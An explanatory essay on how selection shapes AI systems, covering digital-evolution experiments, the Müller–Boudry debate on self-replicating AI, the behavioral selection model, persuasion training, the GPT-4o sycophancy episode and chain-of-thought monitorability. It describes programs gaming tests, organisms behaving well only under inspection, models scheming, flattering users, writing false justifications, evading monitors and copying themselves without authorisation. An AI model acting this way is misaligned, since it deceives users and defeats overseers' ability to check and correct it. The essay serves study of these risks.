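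AI systems can also acquire ready-made parts. Engineers can give a model an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for a particular purpose) or merge two models by combining their weights. A language model could identify a function it lacks and search public libraries for suitable code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic by acquiring genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved.

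These shortcuts make it hard to estimate how long a dangerous trait would take to evolve. A trait that would otherwise take thousands of random mutations could appear in one step if somebody has already written the code for it. But developers can use the same shortcuts to add a safety improvement to a whole line of models at once.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which open competition decides which variants succeed and nobody controls copying. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. Boudry and Friederich rely on much the same distinction in their argument about domestication.

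However, breeders do not always get what they want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by making variants of it and breeding from those that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One variant deleted those files, and the faulty scoring then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks.

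In both cases the researchers controlled the copying completely and still bred programs that didn't work. They noticed the problem and changed the tests, which eventually produced working repairs. The collection cannot show how often such things happen, because its editors chose the most striking of 90 submissions.

### Parasites in Tierra

The classic ecosystem experiment is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray designed in the early 1990s. Ray's programs copied their own instructions within a computer's memory, with occasional errors that produced variants. They competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal.

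Shorter programs spread first because they could copy themselves faster. Parasites evolved next. They left out the computationally demanding copying steps and exploited nearby programs to reproduce. Resistant hosts then evolved, as did hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that some programs eventually cooperated, and according to The Brighter Side of News, cheats then invaded the cooperators.

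Tierra supports the claim that selfish behaviour can evolve without anyone intending it, even among very simple programs. The kind of selfishness that evolves depends on the environment. Tierra's parasites could spread only because one program could use another's instructions. If AI agents shared tools, accounts or computing power, some could similarly take from these shared resources and contribute nothing. Separate accounts and strict permissions would remove many of these opportunities.

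### Organisms that played dead

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives each organism its own protected memory. The organisms are again programs that copy themselves instruction by instruction. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they can earn extra processor time by performing tasks such as adding two numbers, and this lets them copy themselves faster.

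Lehman and colleagues recount that Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations. To do this, he had to stop them from getting better at copying themselves, so he paused the system whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, it went back into the population.

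Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly at other times. They passed the test because they appeared dead during it.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because some organisms performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test, and if it did, it could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the live population and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

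A hypothetical example shows how these organisms could spread despite such a high risk of deletion. Suppose that 1,000 mutants do the task half the time. The test removes about 500. If the others gain 10 percent on the rest of the population in every generation, they will number the equivalent of about 1,070 after eight generations. They take the test only once, when the mutation occurs, but benefit from doing the task in every generation that follows.

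Boudry and Friederich claim that deception cannot explain how selfishness arises, because a system must already be selfish to deceive. The Avida case bears on this claim. Its organisms had no aims, and nobody had selected them for concealment, but the screening itself favoured organisms that behaved well only in the test. This required heritable variation, a difference between the test and normal life, and a benefit from behaving differently outside the test. Randomising the inputs removed the difference, but occasional misbehaviour could still spread.

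An AI developer who discards every model that misbehaves in a recognisable kind of test may therefore end up with models that misbehave elsewhere. Training against a model's visible reasoning carries a similar risk. Developers compare far fewer versions than Avida does, so such a trait has less time to build up. Ofria's final solution suggests that developers should also monitor how models behave in actual use.

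### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first self-copying programs for Tierra and Avida. In *Computational life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random code instead, and self-copying programs emerged. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) gave useful programs an advantage.

Researchers filled 524,288 cells with random 32-byte programs written in the machine code of the Z80 microprocessor. They divided the cells into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial, a formula such as x² + 3, to calculate. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced by a random one. The system then tested programs on three inputs. A program that gave three correct answers had up to a 100 percent chance of interacting with another program, compared with 30 percent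 for one that failed.

In each interaction, the system joined two programs end to end, ran the result as a single program and cut it in half again. The system itself never copied anything, so a program left a copy only if its code happened to write its own bytes over its partner's.

Over a million rounds, evolution regularly produced programs that could both copy themselves and solve their group's task. The first successful copiers used a long chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled the whole program. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate but not copy, so fewer tasks were solved. Later, programs that copied a whole block with a single instruction took over. Copying took up only a few of their bytes, which left room for the task. This takeover also happened without tasks, because compact copiers survive mutations better, but tasks made it considerably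 faster.

A program that solved its task but could not copy itself disappeared. Solving the task helped a self-copying program only because the experimenters had made programs that solved tasks interact more often. When Cicala and colleagues took over the copying, the population solved more of the harder tasks, because programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. In this experiment at least, someone who wanted capable programs had no reason to make them copy themselves.

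Cicala and colleagues also penalised slow programs. A program that passed the test after k steps, out of a maximum of 512, could interact with probability

p = 1 − C · k / 512

where C sets the size of the penalty. With C at 0.3, a program that took 400 steps had a 77 percent chance of interacting, and one that took 100 steps had a 94 percent chance. Many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the right answer.

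In a minority of runs, the programs also evolved to distinguish the test from a real interaction. During the test, the system put the input, a number from 0 to 15, into a memory slot called register D. During an interaction, D always contained 0. Some programs therefore stopped early if D was not 0, which happened 15 times out of 16 in the test, and otherwise carried on. Larger penalties made this behaviour more likely, but it remained uncommon.

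These programs still solved their tasks, so they were not cheating as Ofria's organisms had been. But again, with only 32 bytes of code and a modest incentive, a population came to behave differently in a test because of something the experimenters had not intended as a cue.

### Why breeding for intelligence may be different

People have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. Müller and his co-authors think this is a poor precedent for AI, because the traits people usually select in animals and plants, such as milk yield or fruit size, do not help the organism escape. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, and a system that is better at planning and understanding people may also be better at deceiving its developers and finding gaps in their controls.

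They also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose people try to delete a million unauthorised copies of an AI agent. Each round of deletion removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half the copies of a resistant variant, which starts with 100. After three rounds, about one ordinary copy and 12 resistant ones are left. The resistant share has risen from 0.01 percent to over 90 percent, although the total has fallen to about 13. If the survivors cannot multiply, a few more rounds will probably eliminate them. If they can more than double between rounds, the resistant population will grow.

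The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that, above all, the scientists want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control, which has to be "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side of News, their proposals include human approval before a system can deploy or host itself, records of where adapters and merged models come from, and routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Results from Avida suggest that the tests will need to vary and to continue after release. Complete control is also impossible for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

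### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral*. In an earlier and longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that evolution without human control would be dangerous but does not think AI is close to it.

Boudry's main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks made up of bugs to fix and other coding problems. Since the agents write code, they can also become better at improving themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. This is a breeder scenario by Müller and colleagues' definition.

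The market for AI is harder to classify. Müller and colleagues note that many people copy and modify open-weight models, that platforms may select for engagement, and that attackers select for offensive ability. Even if the original developer breeds for docility, later users can bring selfish traits back. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, just as many farmers bred medieval crop varieties without a central plan. Boudry adds that users' varied preferences make a single type of AI less likely to emerge everywhere, and that harmful products, such as cigarettes designed to be addictive, come from human intentions.

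Boudry's reply justifies the label "breeding", but it offers limited reassurance about the results. Users who want quite different things from their chatbots may still each keep the one they find hardest to give up. Their separate choices would then favor chatbots that are hard to give up, whether or not any user intended this.

Boudry observes that people have bred chess computers for decades, and that the programs now far surpass human grandmasters without having become harder to control. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence automatically produces a desire for power. But chess programs, like cows bred for milk, have been selected for a narrow trait that doesn't help them evade security measures, whereas the general ability that AI developers select for could help an AI do so.

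In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. At a million uses a day, the system would fail this way about ten times a day.

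Boudry answers that dog breeders managed in the same way. But a single failure of a widely used AI system might endanger society, unlike a dog that bites one visitor in 100,000. Dog breeders also seldom had to worry that an animal would behave well only during an inspection.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which could help it replicate, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories the way the human texts they learned from do. Deception in biology benefits the deceiver's genes, but he thinks that deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. This seems too strong, because if a misleading answer helps a model pass a release test or keep a customer, it affects how many copies people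 make.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration formulated for environmental policy. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think that society could collapse, Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle overlooks the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for premature deaths from the fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power, and for blindness that Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, could have prevented. However, he is open to a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes, and both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Their disagreement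 about precaution therefore matters mainly for measures with greater downsides, such as restrictions on open-weight models.

Boudry doubts that even escaped, evolving AI would lead to disaster. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The PNAS paper gives the less comforting example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, whereas cyanobacteria did not depend on the organisms they displaced. Boudry's comparison with parasites therefore applies better to AI systems that still need people to supply electricity and repair machines.

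### Humans and AI as one reproducing unit

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. These are rare occasions when life changed how it stores and passes on information, or when independent units combined into larger ones, as when genes joined into chromosomes and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI has not completed such a transition, since people still maintain it and decide where it may run.

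As an alternative, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that humans and AI might together become a new kind of individual, much as two ancient microbes merged to form the ancestor of all complex cells. He developed this idea further in 2026. His earlier article *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* imagines AI devices that pass their algorithms to the devices of their users' children. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that growing mutual dependence could cause selection to act on humans and AI as a collective.

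If an algorithm could spread only when its user had children, one that made its users ill or infertile would soon disappear. This would overcome Hendrycks's objection that people and AI systems are unrelated, because the algorithm's reproductive success would depend on its user's. It would not necessarily make people happier, since an algorithm that persuaded its users to have more children than they wanted would also spread.

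The arrangement would also be hard to maintain. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, and developers might release 50 generations of models in that time. If people could also copy algorithms from friends or buy them from companies, the algorithms that spread best from person to person would become common long before their effect on family size mattered. Selection among algorithms could then work against selection among the combined units, as happens when abnormal particles multiply inside a mould and kill it.

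### How close AI is to evolving on its own

AI systems have begun to copy themselves in experiments. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which systems did so without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 preprint in which they broke into other machines and copied themselves there without authorisation. However, according to The Brighter Side of News, the original paper, from April 2026, states that no known agent is capable of full self-replication.

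Evolution requires more than a system copying itself once. A system that copies its weights exactly produces a clone, and selection among clones changes nothing. Lewontin's other conditions must also hold, and the process must continue for many generations despite people's efforts to stop it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn these conditions into a check that regulators could carry out. Regulators would ask whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, whether it can produce variants, whether anything selects among them, and whether it can access an environment such as the internet or a cloud service. Many current systems have some of these properties. For example, agents can rewrite their own prompts and memories while they work, and benchmarks and markets select among agents.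 Rana and Singh also propose records of each system's descent and firm limits, including a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing on their own.

Whether a population of escaped agents would last depends on how many copies each one makes, on average, before somebody removes it. If the average is 0.8, 100 agents will dwindle to about 11 after ten generations, and if it is 1.2, they will grow to about 620. People can therefore stop an outbreak without catching every copy, as long as they keep the average below one.

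Evolution makes this less secure. If each agent makes an average of 0.8 copies, the 100 agents would still produce about 400 further copies before dying out. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 has a change that raises its own average above one. The chance that at least one such variant appears is then about a third, compared with zero if all copies are exact. Such a variant could start a growing population.

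## What training and customers select for in a model

Selection also acts on AI systems that stay under their developers' control. Hammond and colleagues compare training to the growth of an organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether the organism survives and reproduces. However, treating training itself as a contest between patterns of thought inside one model helps predict the model's goals.

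### How training selects among motives

Much of today's training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a task, a grading procedure scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This strengthens whatever computation produced those responses. If the model reached the right answer by checking its arithmetic, it will be more likely to check its arithmetic next time. Training will also strengthen a habit of guessing what the grading procedure rewards, if that habit earns the same score.

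In late 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this idea into the "behavioral selection model". They asked which patterns of thought would lead to their own selection. Mallen summarised and extended the model in *Fitness-Seekers* in January 2026. In the model, a pattern of thought leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern, which then influences what the AI system does after release. That influence can have further effects, such as giving the system resources for a long-term project. A pattern's fitness is the influence it ends up with.

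Mallen calls a motive fitness-seeking if its goal is influence after release or a step shortly before that, such as reward. A model with a scheming motive pursues reward only as a means to something that influence would make possible. A third possibility is a kludge, a mix of narrower drives, such as a liking for tidy code and a tendency to agree with the user, that together happen to earn high scores.

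All three can produce almost the same behaviour in training, so reward alone does not determine which one emerges. The outcome then depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, which are any factors that make training more likely to produce one motive than another equally fit one. One is simplicity. Training reinforces a single general goal on every task, but it reinforces a liking for tidy code only when the model writes code, which makes patchworks less likely. Scheming has a different disadvantage, because it needs an extra step of reasoning ("earn reward now, because it serves my real goal later"). If that step never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear.

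The text that a model learns from before reinforcement learning also matters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, training is more likely to produce motives that belong to familiar characters. Human writing contains many conscientious helpers and hardly anyone who cares only about a training reward. But it also contains many flatterers and schemers, so a good result is not guaranteed.

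Mallen himself says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The model is a way to list and compare candidates, and it barely covers how a system's aims might change through reflection or through notes its copies leave for one another.

### Motives that earn the same reward

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model's initial motives can matter. Suppose that before training, a wish to help drives 4 percent of a model's actions, a wish for reward drives 1 percent, and aimless habits drive the other 95 percent. Both wishes lead to correct answers and earn 1 point per task, while the habits earn half a point. Each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its reward relative to the average, as in the replicator equation. After ten rounds, the wish to help drives about 79 percent of actions, the wish for reward nearly 20 percent, and the habits less than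 2 percent. The wish to help still has four times the influence of the wish for reward, and further training will not change that ratio because both earn the same reward.

Now suppose that 2 percent of the tasks have faulty tests, which give a point only to a model that exploits the fault. Actions driven by the wish for reward still earn 1 point on average, but those driven by the wish to help earn 0.98. The two wishes drive equal shares of actions after about 69 rounds, and after 200 rounds the wish for reward drives about 93 percent. A small flaw in grading can therefore outweigh a large head start if training continues long enough.

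Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the faulty tests, so a model that follows instructions can earn those points too. Mallen mentions this as a way to bring well-intentioned motives close to maximum fitness. Real networks are more complicated than the example because motives share weights and can blend, and training can create a motive that was absent at the start.

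Mallen gives a subtler case involving two kinds of reward-seeker. A task-minded model cares about the total reward for a whole task. A step-minded model cares only about the credit that training assigns to the action it is taking now. This credit is called the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task. Suppose a task has three steps, success earns 1 point at the end, and γ is 1. The return at every step is then 1, which equals the reward for the whole task. The two models choose the same actions and receive the same reinforcement, so no amount of training on such tasks will favour either.

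The two models can behave differently if rewards arrive at several steps and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Suppose a model can take 1 point now or wait and get 1.5 points at the next step. The task-minded model waits because 1.5 is more than 1, while the step-minded model takes the point now because the later reward counts for only 0.75. Training reinforces actions according to their discounted return, so it favours the step-minded model in this case.

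Mallen thinks a model concerned only with its current action might be safer than one concerned with the whole task, because a single action leaves almost no room for seizing power, whereas the other model could plan over a task that lasts for weeks. Two models with identical training records could therefore pose different risks.

### Selection between training and release

Developers also test their models and decide which to release, and this step may favor some motives over others that earned the same reward in training. In one proposed test, called an "honest test", the developer truthfully offers a model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and watches what it does. A model that cares only about reward on the current task should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developer then won't release it, while a model that wants influence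 after release has a reason not to.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 80 want to help, 15 want reward and 5 want influence. If a test catches all 15 reward-seekers and the developer discards them, 85 models remain. This removes 15 of the 20 models with unwanted goals, and the influence-seekers' share rises only from 5 to about 6 percent. But if the developer retrains the 15 until they pass, some may come to want influence, or may learn to distrust offers like the one in the test. If a third of them become influence-seekers, there will be ten instead of five, and the test won't detect them.

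Mallen worries most about this second course. It resembles Ofria's experience with the digital organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests, except that a capable model could recognise a test by reasoning about it. He also admits that honest tests may fail from the start, since a model has little reason to believe the offer. Developers can keep some of their best checks out of training so they can still notice misbehaviour. If training keeps producing models that fail those checks, they have to fix the cause or do without the model, which is hard for a company racing its competitors.

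Mallen sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but nobody can yet reliably identify a model's motives. We have better evidence about how selection changes models' behaviour than about their motives.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience does the selecting. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

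For each training item, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both and voted for one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that won the most votes, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience thus selected among varied messages, and training copied the habits behind the winners into the model's weights. Nobody rewarded falsehood as such, and the models had instructions to remain truthful.

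GPT-4o then looked for claims that misrepresented the product, the candidate or the news. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate against the untrained one | Messages with misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
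| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

The paper's abstract matches gains with harms less carefully. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise came from Qwen, which was trained with a different method.

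Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases. The clearest increase was for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the errors were small. A trained model wrote in a post that 80 people had died in a bombing, while the article about it reported at least 78 deaths. In the sales task, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

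El and Zou's conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong for their results. They ran the GPT-4o check on sales pitches three times. In two of the runs, the trained and untrained versions of Llama had exactly the same rate of misrepresentation, 2.54 percent, so the whole increase comes from the other run. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but hardly more persuasive, so it is doubtful that the false claims won customers. They may have accompanied some other habit or come from the training process itself. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this. Llama's social-media posts became more accurate while winning more readers.

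El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic details, such as age, education and income, instead of biographies. The trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent on average, and populist rhetoric in campaign statements by 19 percent. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6 percent. The effects of selection therefore depended on the audience. The increase in populist rhetoric was the most consistent result, occurring with both models, both training methods and both audiences.

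A simulated audience may not share people's tastes, so El and Zou also asked human participants to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, very close to the simulated result. This is evidence that the simulation can predict which pitches appeal to people, at least for sales. It does not show that people would keep preferring a seller who misled them.

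In the experiment, the audience could not check claims and never met the same seller again. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and write a bad review, and deceptive selling is illegal in the United States. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts. Voters and readers have fewer opportunities to do so, since few will look up a death toll. If people start to leave their shopping to AI agents, the simulation could become more realistic, because real buyers would then be language models too.

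Companies that provide models can also limit what others select for. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's commercial service, which rejected the election data. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Selection by users affected an OpenAI model in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

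OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Giving more weight to users' ratings can train a model to flatter, as a calculation with invented scores illustrates. Suppose the main training signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The two answers tie at one third, and above that every round of training pushes the model towards flattery.

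OpenAI then selected a second time, when it decided whether to release the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it followed the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it relied on users' approval, which had helped to create the problem during training.

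OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

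Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding fits this episode in one respect, because people noticed an unwanted trait and removed it. They did so within days because the flattery was blatant. Users might have mistaken milder flattery for friendliness and kept rewarding it. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users rate the model well. This lets people other than satisfied users influence which version survives.

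### Reasoning that developers can read

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers often have another program check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text partly shows developers how a model makes decisions, though other agents usually can't see it. It might also help developers distinguish between motives that earn equal reward, because a model may write down why it is doing something.

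*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Models need it as working memory on hard tasks, and they tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks too. Models that were about to exploit a flaw have written "Let's hack". Developers usually reward the final answer without grading the reasoning, so a model gains little by leaving such remarks out.

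If developers grade a model's reasoning as well as its answers, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but reflects its decisions less faithfully. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can change both, and a penalty for length can remove steps that a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues describe an evolutionary pressure across training runs. If developers repair their training tasks whenever a model writes that it is cheating, the cheating that survives from one run to the next will tend to be the kind that models do not write about.

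In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

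OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra also behaved better than Sol on the whole. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The decline in monitorability makes the aims of such models harder to check, but it is not evidence that Astra's aims are worse.

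In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a team at OpenAI that included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, found that models which predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The team calls its measures imperfect proxies, but expects monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models grow more capable.

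Cost can also favor models that are harder to monitor. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in OpenAI's earlier research, a smaller model with long written reasoning could sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. A company that handles millions of requests may therefore choose the larger model because it is cheaper, even if nobody prefers less legible reasoning.

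According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped Transformer", a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about rivals adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

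### Rewarding legibility

Buyers could make legible models profitable. Suppose a firm has an agent carry out a million tasks, at 10 cents each with a legible model or 8 cents with an opaque one. The opaque model saves $20,000, but the legible model is the better purchase if reading its reasoning prevents one accident that would have cost the firm $50,000. If the accident would have harmed only outsiders who could not claim compensation, the firm has no financial reason to pay extra. Regulators could change this by making the firm liable, or by requiring some level of monitorability before release. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholar Christoph Winter (2026) argues that progress in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

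Buyers and regulators would need measurements of monitorability to compare models on it. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure it, publish the results with each model, and use them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer could go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training.

A clumsy reward for legibility could repeat the mistake with GPT-4o, because a convincing explanation can be inaccurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint. The magazine also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions,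 and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Other tests have found that reading the reasoning helps, so this result may not be typical. But customers who prefer reasoning that sounds sensible could still select for models that produce it, whether or not it is accurate.

A better reward would depend on how much the reasoning reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model's chain of thought for being informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three kinds of model whose reasoning had become less informative, including models trained to be brief and models trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had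 not degraded.

This shows that training can select for legibility as well as against it, but a developer has to want the result enough to pay for the extra stage. The method also rewards reasoning for what it reveals about the output, and models with different motives can produce the same output. A reader could use a chain of thought to predict every action of the task-minded model and the step-minded model without learning which one wrote it.

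## The race between developers as an evolutionary game

While a developer spends three months checking a model before release, its rivals can release theirs. If firms copy the policies of whoever is ahead, careful checking can disappear even though every firm would have preferred an industry that checks. Selection here acts on developers' policies, and AI systems are built under the policy that wins. A model from a firm that skips its tests keeps whatever faults those tests would have caught, so if hasty policies spread, developers would correct unwanted goals less often.

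### The model

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues set out a model of this race that they and others have since extended. Two teams compete to be the first to dominate a field with AI, and in each round a team develops either safely or unsafely. Developing safely costs c and completes one step, while developing unsafely costs nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. In every round, the teams share a small income b in proportion to their speed. The first team to complete W steps wins a prize B, which the teams split if they finish together.

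An unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p if the team was always unsafe and proportionally lower if it was unsafe only some of the time.

In the simplest version, each of 100 teams is either always safe or never safe. A team's fitness is its average earnings per round, and teams imitate more successful ones according to the Fermi rule. This measure rewards speed even without a rival, because an unsafe team collects its prize after W/s rounds instead of W.

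### The two thresholds

Suppose the prize is so large that the income and costs of each round hardly matter. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and get half the prize each, or B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams also split the prize, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safe development is therefore better for both teams if

B/2W > (1 − p) · sB/2W, which means p > 1 − 1/s

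When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the unsafe team wins the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round on average, and the safe team gets almost nothing. Han and colleagues say that selection favours safety if one safe team is more likely to take over an unsafe population than one unsafe team is to take over a safe population. In a large population, this is true if safe teams earn more against an equal mix of both types:

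B/2W + 0 > (1 − p) · (sB/W + sB/2W), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins only half a prize against a safe rival. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development earns developers more and selection favours it. Above 78 percent, the same is true of safe development. Han and colleagues call the range between the two the dilemma zone, where all developers would be better off safe but selection favours unsafe policies.

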